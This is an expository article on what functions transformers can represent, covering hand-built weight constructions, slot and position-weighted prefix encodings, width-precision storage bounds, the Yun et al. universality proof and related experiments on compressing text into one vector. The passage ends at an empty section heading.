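# What transformers can represent: proofs by construction and their limits

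## What it means for a transformer to represent a function

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and computes a vector for each. Nearly all large language models are transformers. They produce text by turning the vector at the last position into a probability for each possible next token. The function a transformer computes depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

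Theorists have done a large body of work on which functions a transformer could compute with suitable weights, whether or not training would find those weights. They usually write the weights down by hand and prove that a transformer with those weights computes a stated function, which is called a proof by construction. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects the standard constructions in one notation, from arithmetic to looking up a token by its position. To read such a proof, one needs to know the parts of the network and exactly what is being claimed, because "a transformer can compute f" has at least three meanings.

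### The parts

Write the input as $w_1 w_2 \dots w_n$, with every token drawn from a finite vocabulary. The prefix at position $t$ is $w_1 \dots w_t$, the current token included. The network first replaces each token by a vector of $d$ numbers, its token embedding $E(w_t)$, and adds a positional encoding $P(t)$, a vector that depends on where the token stands:

$$h_t^{(0)} = E(w_t) + P(t)$$

The positional encoding represents word order. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) explains that without it, the network would treat its input as a bag of words (unless a mask, described below, restores some of the order).

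A stack of $L$ layers then updates the vectors. The vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, written $h_t^{(\ell)}$, is the hidden state at that position. Each layer works in two steps, and only attention, the first of them, moves information between positions. Attention multiplies every hidden state by three matrices to get a query $q_t = W_Q h_t$, a key $k_t = W_K h_t$ and a value $v_t = W_V h_t$. The dot product of a query with a key gives a score, a weighting function turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{t,j}$ that sum to one, and the result is a weighted sum of values:

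$$s_{t,j} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}, \qquad a_t = \sum_{j} \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j$$

$d_{\text{key}}$ is the number of coordinates in a key. Real layers run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combine the results. Transformers that generate text also apply a causal mask, which sets $s_{t,j} = -\infty$ whenever $j > t$ so that later positions get zero weight.

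The feed-forward step then treats each position separately:

$$\mathrm{ff}(x) = W_2\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$$

Both steps add their result to the vector they started from, so $u_t = h_t + a_t$ and the new hidden state is $u_t + \mathrm{ff}(u_t)$. Constructions rely heavily on this residual connection, and usually each layer writes only into coordinates that still hold zero. Yang and colleagues compare the result to a straight-line program, because each layer sets a few new variables and can read all the old ones.

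Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Most current models normalize before each step (pre-norm), while the original transformer normalized after it (post-norm). Many constructions leave normalization out and some need it, and this difference affects what they prove.

The output layer multiplies the last hidden state $h_t^{(L)}$ by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token and converts the result into a next-token distribution. For a yes-or-no question, a single row $r$ is enough, and the network accepts if $r \cdot h_t^{(L)}$ exceeds a threshold. The feed-forward and output layers that turn a hidden state into an answer make up the readout map.

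### Three kinds of attention

In practice, transformers compute attention weights with the softmax function, $\alpha_{t,j} = e^{s_{t,j}} / \sum_k e^{s_{t,k}}$, which gives every unmasked position some weight, however low its score. Theorists often replace softmax with a simpler rule. Average-hard attention splits the weight equally among the positions with the highest score. Unique-hard attention gives all the weight to one highest-scoring position, choosing the leftmost or the rightmost if there is a tie. With scores 2, 5 and 5, softmax gives weights of about 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49; average-hard attention gives 0, ½ and ½; rightmost unique-hard attention gives 0, 0 and 1.

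Hard attention simplifies proofs because it returns the selected value with nothing mixed in. Softmax attention can approximate it. If one position's score exceeds every other by at least $\gamma$, the softmax attention weights on an input of $n$ tokens differ from the hard ones by at most $2ne^{-\gamma}$ in total, by a lemma that Yang and colleagues reproduce. Multiplying the queries by $\log(8N)/\gamma$ makes this bound at most ¼ for every input of up to $N$ tokens, so a feed-forward layer can correctly round a retrieved 0 or 1. However, this scaling makes the model's parameters depend on $N$.

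Softmax and average-hard attention can also average over positions, which unique-hard attention cannot do. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are zero, all scores are equal, so under a causal mask $a_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j \le t} v_j$. Such a head can compute the fraction of positions in the prefix that have some property.

### The hidden state depends on the prefix alone

Under a causal mask, nothing after position $t$ can affect the hidden state at $t$. The proof is by induction on the layers. At the start, $h_t^{(0)}$ depends only on the token $w_t$ and its position $t$. Suppose that after some layer, every hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position. In the next layer, attention at position $t$ combines values from positions $1$ to $t$, which depend only on $w_1 \dots w_t$. The residual connection, normalization and feed-forward step use nothing from any other position, so the new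 hidden state at $t$ is also a function of $w_1 \dots w_t$.

The positional encoding must depend on $t$ and not on the total length $n$. Some constructions use $t/n$ as an encoding, so adding a token at the end changes the encoding of every earlier position, and with it the hidden states. Encodings such as $t$, $1/t$ or the sine waves of the original transformer stay the same when a token is added.

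The result shows that the hidden state is some function of the prefix, but not which one. If every weight is zero, for example, the hidden state retains nothing of the prefix. Since the output layer gives the same answer for any two prefixes that lead to the same final hidden state, a transformer that computes f must send prefixes with different values of f to different final hidden states.

### Three claims about one small function

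Let f be a function on strings of a's and b's that is 1 if the prefix contains a b and 0 otherwise. The embedding of b has 1 in its first coordinate, and the embedding of a has 0 there. One head with $W_Q = W_K = 0$ writes the average of that coordinate into the second coordinate. After $t$ letters, $m$ of them b's, the second coordinate holds $m/t$. The network accepts if $m/t$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$.

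For prefixes of up to $N$ letters, $\theta = 1/(2N)$ works, since the average is 0 without a b and at least $1/N$ with one. For $N = 10$ the threshold is 0.05. The same weights fail on a prefix of 20 letters with a single b, where the average is exactly 0.05. This construction proves that for every $N$ there are weights that compute f on all prefixes of length at most $N$. That alone is a weak claim, because only finitely many prefixes are that short, and Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) point out in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* that a large enough model could simply memorize the answers. It is more informative to know how fast the network has to grow with $N$. In this construction the network stays the same size and only $\theta$ changes.

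When $\theta = 0$, the average exceeds $\theta$ exactly when the prefix contains a b, so a single choice of weights computes f at every length, rather than a different choice for each length. A table cannot do this, because there are infinitely many prefixes and a finite network can store only finitely many of them.

But the all-lengths version fails when the model has finite precision. A lone b contributes $1/t$, which shrinks as the prefix grows. If the model stores numbers with $p$ bits after the binary point, $1/t$ rounds to zero once $t$ passes $2^{p+1}$, and the model can no longer detect the b. Giving b a higher score than a only postpones the problem. With score $c$ for b and 0 for a, a lone b gets weight $e^c/(e^c + t - 1)$. For $c = 10$, that weight is above ½ up to about 22,000 letters but falls to 0.02 at a million. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024)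 gives the general lemma that if the scores stay between fixed bounds, every softmax weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the input length $n$ grows.

Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, proved a similar result for a closely related task, in which the model must spread its prediction evenly over the tokens absent from the input. If a single layer with uniform attention scores absent tokens above present ones by more than $C$ on inputs of one and two tokens, and a balance condition on those scores holds, then it still scores absent tokens higher at every length $s$ the task allows, but the guaranteed gap is only $2C/s$.

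For the letter b, letting the scores grow solves the problem. If the positional encoding includes $\log t$, the query and key can be arranged so that a b gets score $2\log t$. A lone b then has weight $t^2/(t^2 + t - 1)$, which never falls below 0.8. A single choice of weights with softmax attention therefore gives a safe margin at all lengths, but the encoding grows without bound. Average-hard attention achieves the same effect without such an encoding, because it puts all its weight on the b's whenever there is at least one.

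The expressivity of an architecture is the set of functions it can compute with some choice of weights, whether or not training would find those weights. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) gives a definition of the same form, in which some classifier in the class is right on every input, and notes that it does not require anyone to be able to find the classifier from data. Learnability adds the requirement that training on finite data reaches weights that compute the function.

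Training works well on the letter-b function. Altabaa and colleagues tested a version called Any, in which the model must decide whether a string of bits contains a 1. They trained small transformers separately at each length from 8 to 256 bits, and these learned the task. They also trained models on strings of 8 to 32 bits and tested them on strings of up to 256, and some stayed accurate throughout. This was a fair test of a vanishing signal, because they made ones rare so that both answers were equally likely, and most positive strings of length 256 therefore contain only one or two. Success here meant that at least one of five random seeds, in at least one of 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding, stayed above 90% on a scale where guessing scores zero. Some training runs therefore find a solution that holds at eight times the longest training length. This is good evidence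 that the function is learnable at the lengths tested, but no experiment of this kind can cover all lengths.

Training can fail to find a function that a transformer can represent. One example is PARITY, which asks whether the number of ones in a string is even. For eight-bit strings, uniform attention gives the fraction of ones, which takes nine possible values, and a feed-forward layer can compute a zigzag function that alternates between 0 and 1 on those values. Yet when Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on 65,536 examples of eight-bit PARITY, final accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7% and 59.1%, even though there are only 256 different strings of that length.

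A fourth statement, which goes beyond these three, is that a particular trained model computes f in the same way as some construction. The models that solved Any may average over the prefix, pick out the ones, or do something nobody has written down, and their accuracy does not show which.

### What a construction may spend

Expressivity results mean little unless they specify what the network may use. *Why Code, Why Now* notes that the class of all functions trivially contains a correct classifier for every language, including undecidable ones. Transformers can have the same problem because of the positional encoding. Suppose one coordinate of $P(t)$ is 1 if the $t$-th computer program eventually halts and 0 otherwise. A transformer that copies this coordinate to its output provably "decides" the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend limiting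 how hard the encodings and weights may be to compute.

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, list the resources that theorems usually track:

- width, the number $d$ of coordinates in a hidden state (some authors use the word for the product of $d$, the number of heads and the precision)
- depth, the number $L$ of layers
- the number $H$ of heads in a layer
- precision, the number $p$ of bits with which the model stores each number
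- intermediate tokens, which the model writes and reads back before it answers; this is chain of thought, and with enough of it a transformer can simulate any computation

The list leaves out input length because the same weights apply to inputs of any length, much as a finite automaton does. Theorems commonly hold $L$ and $H$ constant and let width or precision grow with the length $n$. Precision of about $\log n$ bits is the usual choice because, with a fixed number of bits, the weights of a uniform average round to zero on long inputs, as in the example of the letter b. Some resources can be traded for others. For example, $H$ successive layers with one head each can do anything that one layer with $H$ heads can. If width may grow as fast as the input, attention can collect the whole input at one position and the feed-forward layer can do all the remaining work, so a theorem proved that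 way shows little about attention or depth.

Two research traditions work on these questions, and they tend to prove different claims. Approximation theory treats a transformer as a function from sequences of vectors to sequences of vectors. In its founding result, Yun and colleagues showed that transformers with positional encodings can approximate any continuous function of this kind on a closed and bounded domain to within any error $\epsilon$. The proof divides the domain into small cubes, replaces the function by a constant on each cube, and uses attention to give every token a label that depends on the whole sequence, so that feed-forward layers can return the right constant. The sequence length is fixed. Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025) survey later results in *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* and observe that such guarantees often establish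 existence without addressing optimization. The formal-language tradition, surveyed by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, compares transformers with automata, logics and Boolean circuits on strings of unbounded length over a finite alphabet. The length is unbounded because a maximum would make every language finite and remove many of the distinctions between easy and hard languages. Researchers in this tradition aim for theorems that cover all lengths, though often with an encoding or a precision that grows with the input. Strobl and colleagues leave trainability aside but call expressivity a prerequisite for it, since no training method can find weights that do not exist.

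## Storing a prefix in separate slots of one hidden state

If a hidden state stores the whole prefix, no two prefixes share a hidden state, and the state contains enough information for the readout map to compute any function of the prefix. A slot encoding reserves separate coordinates for the token at each position. Let the alphabet have $A$ symbols, and let $N$ be the length of the longest prefix the network must handle. The encoding has $N$ slots of $A$ coordinates each. Coordinate $(i,a)$ is 1 if the $i$-th token is $a$ and 0 otherwise, and slots beyond the end of the prefix hold only zeros.

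### Binding a token to its position

The input at position $j$ concatenates two one-hot vectors. The token vector has $A$ coordinates, with a 1 in the coordinate for $w_j$, and the position vector has $N$ coordinates, with a 1 in the $j$-th. The token embedding and the positional encoding use different coordinates of the input, so adding them produces this concatenation.

The network now needs a bit that is 1 for "b at position 1" and 0 for every other combination. The value matrix $W_V$ of an attention head cannot produce it, because no linear map can. Suppose $g$ is linear, and write $g(b,1)$ for its value on $E(b) + P(1)$. Then $g(b,1)$ is a token part plus a position part, and so

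$$g(b,1) + g(a,2) = g(a,1) + g(b,2),$$

since both sides add up the same four parts. The bit we want would make the left side 1 and the right side 0. This argument applies to any embeddings, one-hot or not.

If a first-layer head with uniform attention averages such values, the result depends only on the length of the prefix and how many times each token occurs. The prefixes "abb" and "bab" have the same letter counts and the same last letter, so even with the residual connection, both have the same vector at the last position after the attention step.

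The feed-forward step can do the binding because ReLU is not linear. It uses one unit for each pair of a position $i$ and a symbol $a$:

$$z_j[i,a] = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{token bit}_a + \text{position bit}_i - 1)$$

The two bits add up to 2 if both are on and to at most 1 otherwise, so the unit computes their logical AND, returning 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, prove the general version, in which subtracting $m-1$ from the sum of $m$ bits gives the AND of all of them. The blog post *Implementing an SHA transformer by hand* has working code for the same method. It divides the hidden state into "registers", uses attention layers to copy shifted tokens into two of them, and computes their AND with a bias of −1.

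In the first layer, the value matrix is zero, so attention has no effect, and the feed-forward step binds each token to its position. Each position now holds $NA$ bits, exactly one of which is 1. In the second layer, a head with $W_Q = W_K = 0$ averages these bits over the prefix and writes the result into a fresh block of $NA$ coordinates. Only position $i$ can contribute to slot $i$, so at position $t$ the coordinate for the token in each filled slot holds $1/t$, and every other coordinate in the block holds 0.

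The average already identifies the prefix, but its entries shrink as $t$ grows. The second feed-forward step removes this dependence on $t$ by applying

$$\min(1, Nx) = N\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - N\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1/N)$$

to each coordinate. This is a special case of the comparison recipe in Yang and colleagues, which gives wrong answers for inputs strictly between 0 and a chosen tolerance. With the tolerance at $1/N$, no such input occurs, because every nonzero entry is $1/t$ with $t \le N$.

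Take the prefix "bab" with $A = 2$ and $N = 4$. The column headings give the position and the letter:

| | 1a | 1b | 2a | 2b | 3a | 3b | 4a | 4b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bits at position 1 (b) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bits at position 2 (a) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bits at position 3 (b) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| average at position 3 | 0 | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 | 0 | ⅓ | 0 | 0 |
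| after clipping | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Clipping turns 4 × ⅓ into 1 and leaves the zeros unchanged. The fourth slot stays empty, which shows that the prefix has three letters. For "abb" the last row would be 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. The same pass also encodes the shorter prefixes. Position 2, for example, holds 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, the encoding of "ba". The readout map then receives only 0s and 1s, and a large enough feed-forward layer can look up any function of them in a truth table.

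The steps use only equal attention scores, so they work with ordinary softmax, but they need enough precision to distinguish $1/N$ from 0. If the network clips with a factor of $2N$ instead of $N$, the result is still exactly 1 even when rounding reduces $1/N$ by up to half, so about $\log_2 N$ bits after the binary point are enough. Rounding causes trouble in practice too. *Implementing an SHA transformer by hand* explains that its author wrote the weights by hand after trying Tracr, a DeepMind compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. Beyond about 400 tokens, ones and zeros in the compiled model became indistinguishable, and the SHA-2 hash function works on blocks of 512 bits.

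### One attention head per position

Attention can also bind tokens to positions itself, because the weight on each value can depend on position. With $N$ heads, head $i$ can attend only to position $i$ and copy the one-hot token vector there into slot $i$. Each position's key is its one-hot position vector. Head $i$'s query must be the same at every position, with a 1 in coordinate $i$ and 0 elsewhere. A linear map can produce this query because the position bits always sum to 1. Position $i$ then scores 1 and all others score 0.

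When $t < i$, slot $i$ should be empty, but the causal mask hides position $i$ and all the remaining scores tie at 0, so average-hard attention fills the slot with a mixture of the whole prefix. A feed-forward unit can correct this by computing ReLU(slot value + $s$ − 1), where $s$ is the sum of position bits $i$ to $N$. This sum is 1 when $t \ge i$, which leaves the slot unchanged, and 0 when $t < i$, which sets the slot to 0.

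Svete and Cotterell use a version of this design to represent n-gram language models, in which the next-token distribution depends only on the previous $n-1$ tokens. Their $n-1$ heads look back a fixed distance rather than at fixed positions. The head for distance $h$ compares a query at position $t$ with a key at position $j$:

$$q_t = \left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{t}},\ \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{t}}\right), \qquad k_j = \left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{j+h}},\ \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{j+h}}\right)$$

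Both vectors have length 1, so their dot product is largest when they are equal, which happens at $j = t - h$. The concatenated outputs of the heads form a slot encoding of the last $n-1$ tokens. Padding at the start of the string ensures that position $t - h$ exists for every head.

This encoding of position works at any length, whereas one-hot positions work only up to length $N$. However, it depends on hard attention. The best score exceeds its neighbours by only about $1/(8t^3)$, so softmax would need enormous scores to pick out the right position on a long input. With one-hot positions the gap is always 1, so multiplying the queries by a factor of order $\log N$ is enough.

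Svete and Cotterell also replace the $n-1$ heads with $n-1$ layers of one head each. Each layer attends to the previous position and copies the information already gathered there. Because these different networks compute the same distribution, Svete and Cotterell conclude that inspecting single components, such as the positions that heads attend to, gives no standard way to tell whether a model has learned an n-gram model.

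### What the slots cost

The slots take up $NA$ coordinates. The construction above uses another $NA$ for the bound bits and $N + A$ for the input, but it can avoid the extra $NA$ by adding the averages to the bound bits. The current token's coordinate then holds $1 + 1/t$ instead of $1/t$, and clipping still returns 1. For "bab", this cuts the total width from 22 to 14. If the model uses layer normalization, the construction can store every coordinate together with its negative, as Yang and colleagues describe. The mean is then zero, so normalization only rescales the vector, but the width doubles.

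For a language model's vocabulary, one-hot slots are hopeless. With 100,000 possible tokens, a single slot needs 100,000 coordinates. Binary codes are much shorter. Each slot then holds the $\lceil \log_2 A \rceil$ bits of the token's number plus a presence bit, because otherwise a token with the code 00…0 would look like an empty slot. The same ReLU units bind the code bits to positions, and the presence bit is just the position bit. The width falls to about $N \log_2 A$, or 18 coordinates per slot for 100,000 tokens. (If no token has the all-zero code, the presence bit is unnecessary.)

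A hidden state with 8,192 coordinates can hold at most 455 such slots. Longer prefixes require a wider network, so the construction gives a different network for each maximum length. This limits how much it proves about transformers of a fixed size.

### A bound on every encoding

Binary slots use each coordinate for a single bit, although a real model stores perhaps 16 bits there. A cleverer encoding could hold more, and a counting argument shows how much more. A hidden state with $d$ coordinates of $p$ bits each can take at most $2^{dp}$ different values. There are $A^N$ prefixes of length $N$. Each needs its own hidden state, so storing every prefix requires $2^{dp} \ge A^N$, or, taking logarithms,

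$$d \cdot p \;\ge\; N \log_2 A.$$

The argument holds for any weights, any number of layers and any kind of attention. Including the shorter prefixes at most doubles the count, which adds less than one bit.

For a width of 8,192, 16 bits per coordinate and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the left side is 131,072 bits. Each token needs $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits, so one hidden state can store every prefix only up to a length of about 7,900 tokens, which is about 17 times as many as the binary slots hold. Storing every prefix of 100,000 tokens at the same precision would require a width of almost 104,000.

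The bound applies to the product of width and precision, so an encoding can have a small width if its numbers have many digits. Svete and Cotterell give a third construction, with one head and one layer, that writes the history as the digits of a number. The precision it needs grows in proportion to the length of the string.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) state the same inequality for a model's input vectors in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, and measure how much of this capacity language models can use. They kept a trained model's weights fixed and, for each text, searched for one input vector that would make the model reproduce it. Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, reproduced book passages of up to 1,568 tokens and sequences of randomly chosen words of up to 792 tokens. It did equally well on fan fiction published after its release,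 so memorized books do not explain the result.

Book text takes fewer bits per token than random words because the model can predict much of it. The two capacities are close when measured in bits. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty by about 4,870 bits for books and 4,540 for random words. In Llama-3.1-8B the vector has 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each, so both figures are only about 7% of the 65,536 bits available.

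These token counts come from a lenient test. Kuratov and colleagues required 99% of tokens to be right, and they gave the model the correct preceding tokens at each step. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) let the model generate freely and found that one early mistake could make everything after it wrong. On 1,568-token passages, Llama-3.1-8B got 99.96% of tokens right when given the correct preceding tokens, but only 40% when it had to continue from its own output. They then lengthened the target one token at a time until they could no longer find a vector that reproduced all of it. With this method they reconstructed 1,438 tokens exactly on average, or 1,697 when they restricted the search to a low-dimensional subspace.

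Tarasov and colleagues found that capacity fell when they kept only a model's first few layers, and that it was also lower in narrower models. The limit they measured therefore depends on the network that decodes the vector as well as on the vector itself. Placing such a vector before a prompt also made the models worse at other tasks, even when the original text was still present. The vectors seem to make the model recite a text without giving it information it can use in other ways.

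Both experiments show that a trained transformer can reconstruct more than a thousand tokens from one vector. But the vectors came from a separate search for each text, and a transformer reading the same text may not produce similar ones. The experiments therefore don't establish whether the map from prefixes to a trained model's own hidden states is injective, meaning that each state identifies its prefix.

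### Why one state need not hold everything

The bound applies to a single hidden state, but a transformer keeps one for every position, and later positions can attend to all the earlier ones. In the example with 8,192 coordinates, each hidden state has 131,072 bits, and recording its own token takes fewer than 17 of them. Total storage grows with the prefix, so the hidden states together can always hold it.

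Suppose a model has to repeat a text of 50,000 tokens. A single hidden state of this width cannot store an arbitrary text of that length. But to write the $i$-th token of the copy, the model needs only the $i$-th token of the original, which one attention head can fetch. Yang and colleagues give several ways to look up a token by its position. Some of these use a fixed number of coordinates for any input length, though the numbers stored in them get longer as the input grows. A recurrent network passes a single vector of fixed size from one token to the next, so it cannot look back at the original.

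The final hidden state also only has to distinguish prefixes that require different outputs, so one bit is enough for a yes-or-no question. The storage bound therefore limits constructions that first collect the whole prefix in one vector and then compute from it. It does not show that a narrow transformer cannot compute a function of a long prefix.

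## Storing a prefix as position-weighted sums

A slot encoding uses more coordinates as the prefix gets longer. The storage bound limits only the product of width and precision, so a construction can instead write the whole prefix into the digits of a single coordinate. Positional weighting does this by multiplying each token's code by a weight that depends on the token's position and adding the results. The proof of the best-known universality theorem for transformers also relies on sums of this kind.

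### One number for the whole prefix

Number the $A$ symbols of the alphabet from 1 to $A$, and let $D(w_i)$ be the number of the $i$-th token. Choose a base $B$ greater than $A$. The code of the prefix is

$$S_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} D(w_i)\, B^{-i},$$

which in base $B$ reads as a point followed by the digits $D(w_1), D(w_2), \dots, D(w_t)$. No token uses the digit 0, so the first 0 marks the end of the prefix. Two different prefixes therefore never have the same code, even if their lengths differ.

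Take the bits 1, 0, 1. With digit 1 for the bit 0 and digit 2 for the bit 1, the digits are 2, 1, 2. In base 3 the code is

$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{2}{27} = \frac{23}{27}.$$

### The head that computes the sum

Softmax turns scores that fall in a straight line into weights that shrink by a constant factor. Suppose the positional encoding has one coordinate that holds the position $j$ and another that always holds 1. The key copies $j$, and the query multiplies the constant by $-\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}\,\ln B$, so position $j$ gets the score $-j \ln B$. Since $e^{-j\ln B} = B^{-j}$, the attention weights under a causal mask are

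$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{B^{-j}}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} B^{-k} = \frac{1 - B^{-t}}{B-1}.$$

If the value at position $j$ is the digit $D(w_j)$, the head's output is $y_t = S_t / Z_t$. The normalizer $Z_t$ depends on the length of the prefix but not on its tokens. In the example, $Z_3 = 13/27$, the weights are 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13, and the output is 23/13, or about 1.77.

Because of the normalizer, the output alone does not identify the prefix. The prefixes 0, 00 and 000 all give an output of 1. A weighted average of equal numbers is always that number, so changing the digits or weights would not help. But the positional encoding contains $t$, and the residual connection keeps it in the hidden state with $y_t$. Prefixes of the same length have the same $Z_t$, so their outputs differ whenever their codes do, and the pair $(y_t, t)$ identifies the prefix.

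To decode the example, multiply the output by $Z_3$, which gives 23/27 again. Multiplying by 3 then moves one digit at a time in front of the point:

- 3 × 23/27 = 2 + 5/9, so the first digit is 2
- 3 × 5/9 = 1 + 2/3, so the next digit is 1
- 3 × 2/3 = 2, so the last digit is 2 and nothing remains

The digits 2, 1, 2 stand for the bits 1, 0, 1. A transformer does not have to carry out these steps, because a large enough readout map can assign an answer to each pair $(y_t, t)$ directly.

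### The price in digits

Two prefixes of length $N$ that differ only in their last token can have codes just $B^{-N}$ apart. Dividing by the normalizer widens this gap by a factor of about $B-1$, which matters little when $N$ is large. Keeping all the codes distinct takes about $N \log_2 B$ bits. A double-precision (64-bit) number has 53 significant bits, and $53/\log_2 3 \approx 33.4$, so it can hold 33 base-3 digits. Double precision can store a number as small as $3^{-40}$ by itself, but adding that number to 2/3 leaves 2/3 unchanged.

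Reserving the digit 0 wastes some of this capacity. The hidden state already contains $t$, so the code does not have to mark where the prefix ends, and digits from 0 to $A-1$ in base $A$ are enough. The code then needs only $N \log_2 A$ bits, which is exactly the storage bound, and a double-precision number holds 53 bits of input.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each digit takes 16.6 bits, so a double-precision number holds only three tokens, and a 16-bit floating-point number cannot hold even one. The scores also become so extreme that the first token gets about 99.999% of the weight, leaving about 0.001% for all the others combined.

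In *Every Bit Counts*, Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026) determined exactly how much precision a transformer with one softmax layer needs to decide whether two bit strings of length $2p-1$ are equal. With a suitable encoding of the input, $p$ bits of fixed-point precision are enough, but no choice of weights works with $p-1$. Their construction also uses the normalizer to carry information. The numerator of the attention average compares the first halves of the strings, and the denominator compares the second halves. At 8 bits, a common precision for compressed models, the limit is 15-bit strings, and at 4 bits it is 7-bit strings. The result is for a single layer and doesn't show that deeper models have the same limit.

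### Favouring early or recent tokens

Changing the sign of the scores to $+j \ln B$ reverses the weights. The newest token then has the largest weight, and each earlier token has $1/B$ times the weight of the next. Apart from the normalizer, the head computes

$$R_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} D(w_j)\, B^{-(t-j)} = D(w_t) + \frac{R_{t-1}}{B}.$$

For the bits 1, 0, 0, with digits 2, 1, 1, the head that favours early tokens returns 22/13 and the one that favours recent tokens returns 14/13. (For 1, 0, 1 both return 23/13, because the string reads the same backwards.)

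Both versions store the same information in exact arithmetic, but rounding makes them lose opposite ends of the prefix. If early tokens have the large weights, a base-3 code in double precision practically stops changing after about 33 tokens, so later tokens are lost. If recent tokens have the large weights, each new token shifts the older ones down by one digit, and the code retains roughly the last 33 tokens.

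Favouring recent tokens suits an n-gram model, which needs only the last $n-1$ tokens. It also makes $t$ unnecessary on long inputs, because the normalizer quickly approaches the constant $B/(B-1)$. Favouring early tokens is useful when the answer depends on how the text begins, for example when the first few words contain an instruction.

### Universal approximation

Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers Universal Approximators of Sequence-to-Sequence Functions?*, built a number of this kind with many layers of attention and used it to prove their universality theorem. Fix a sequence length $n$, and let every token be a vector of $d$ real numbers. For every continuous function $f$ from a closed and bounded set of such sequences to sequences of the same shape, every $\epsilon > 0$ and every finite $r \ge 1$, there is a transformer $g$ with positional encodings such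 that

$$\left( \int \lVert f(X) - g(X) \rVert_r^r \, dX \right)^{1/r} \le \epsilon.$$

Each layer of $g$ has two heads with one-dimensional queries, keys and values, and a feed-forward step with four hidden units. These sizes don't depend on $n$, $d$, $f$ or $\epsilon$; only the depth grows. There is no layer normalization and no causal mask, so every token can attend to the whole sequence. Without positional encodings, the theorem holds for continuous functions that are permutation equivariant, meaning that reordering the input tokens reorders the outputs in the same way. The integral averages the error over the domain, so $g$ may be badly wrong on a small part of it.

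In the first step of the proof, feed-forward layers quantize the input by rounding every coordinate down to a multiple of a small number $\delta$, which leaves finitely many possible sequences. The positional encoding adds $j-1$ to each coordinate of the $j$-th token, so if all the original coordinates lie between 0 and 1, tokens at different positions fall in different ranges.

Attention then computes a contextual mapping, which gives each token a number that appears nowhere else in its sequence or in any other sequence. In an example from Yun and colleagues, the word "I" must get different numbers in "I am happy" and "I am Bob". Averaging the tokens would not be enough, because different sequences can have the same average.

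To build this mapping, the construction first combines the $d$ coordinates of each token into a single identifier, using powers of $1/\delta$ as weights. The attention layers then handle the possible identifiers in increasing order, one per layer. In each layer, one head finds the largest identifier in the sequence and the other finds the smallest. If a token has the layer's identifier, the layer increases it by $\delta^{-d}$ times the difference between the largest and smallest. That token now has the largest value, so it influences the next shift.

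Suppose two tokens have values 0.25 and 0.75, with $d = 1$, $\delta = 1/4$ and no positional encodings. The first shift adds 4 × 0.5 to the smaller value, giving 2.25. The second adds 4 × (2.25 − 0.75) to the other value, giving 6.75. Both original values can be recovered from 6.75. Its fractional part, 0.75, is the larger one. Its whole part, 6, is 12 times their difference, so the difference is 0.5 and the smaller one is 0.25. A last attention layer multiplies 6.75 by 64 and adds the result to both shifted values, giving 434.25 and 438.75. Each of these numbers identifies both the sequence and the token within it.

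Now take $n$ tokens with identifiers $l_1 < \dots < l_n$. Let $g_i = l_{i+1} - l_i$ be the gap between neighbouring identifiers, and let $B = \delta^{-d}$. The number for the sequence is

$$B^n (g_1 + \dots + g_{n-1}) - B^{n-1} g_1 - B^{n-2} g_2 - \dots - B\, g_{n-1} + l_n.$$

This is a position-weighted sum in base $B$, with the gaps as its digits. Yun and colleagues show that it determines the sequence by recovering $l_n$ first. The other terms are all multiples of a coarser unit, so they cannot cancel a change in $l_n$. They then recover $l_{n-1}$ in the same way, and so on. For a sequence of $n$ tokens, the final numbers have about $2n$ digits in this base.

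Finally, feed-forward layers map each number to the required output, using one layer per number. The construction so far uses hard attention and a special activation function. Scaling up the scores makes softmax approximate hard attention, and four ReLU units approximate each special unit, which is why the theorem has four hidden units.

The construction uses about $n\delta^{-d}$ attention layers, but its last stage needs on the order of $n\delta^{-dn}$ feed-forward layers. With $d = 1$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 10$, that is 101 attention layers and about 100 billion feed-forward layers. Yun and colleagues argue that no construction can use far fewer parameters in the worst case. If $f$ is continuous but has no further structure, its values on different cubes of the grid can be almost unrelated, and the network has to store all of them. The theorem therefore shows that attention can collect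 the context, but the feed-forward layers then have to look up the output in an enormous table.

### Fewer layers of attention

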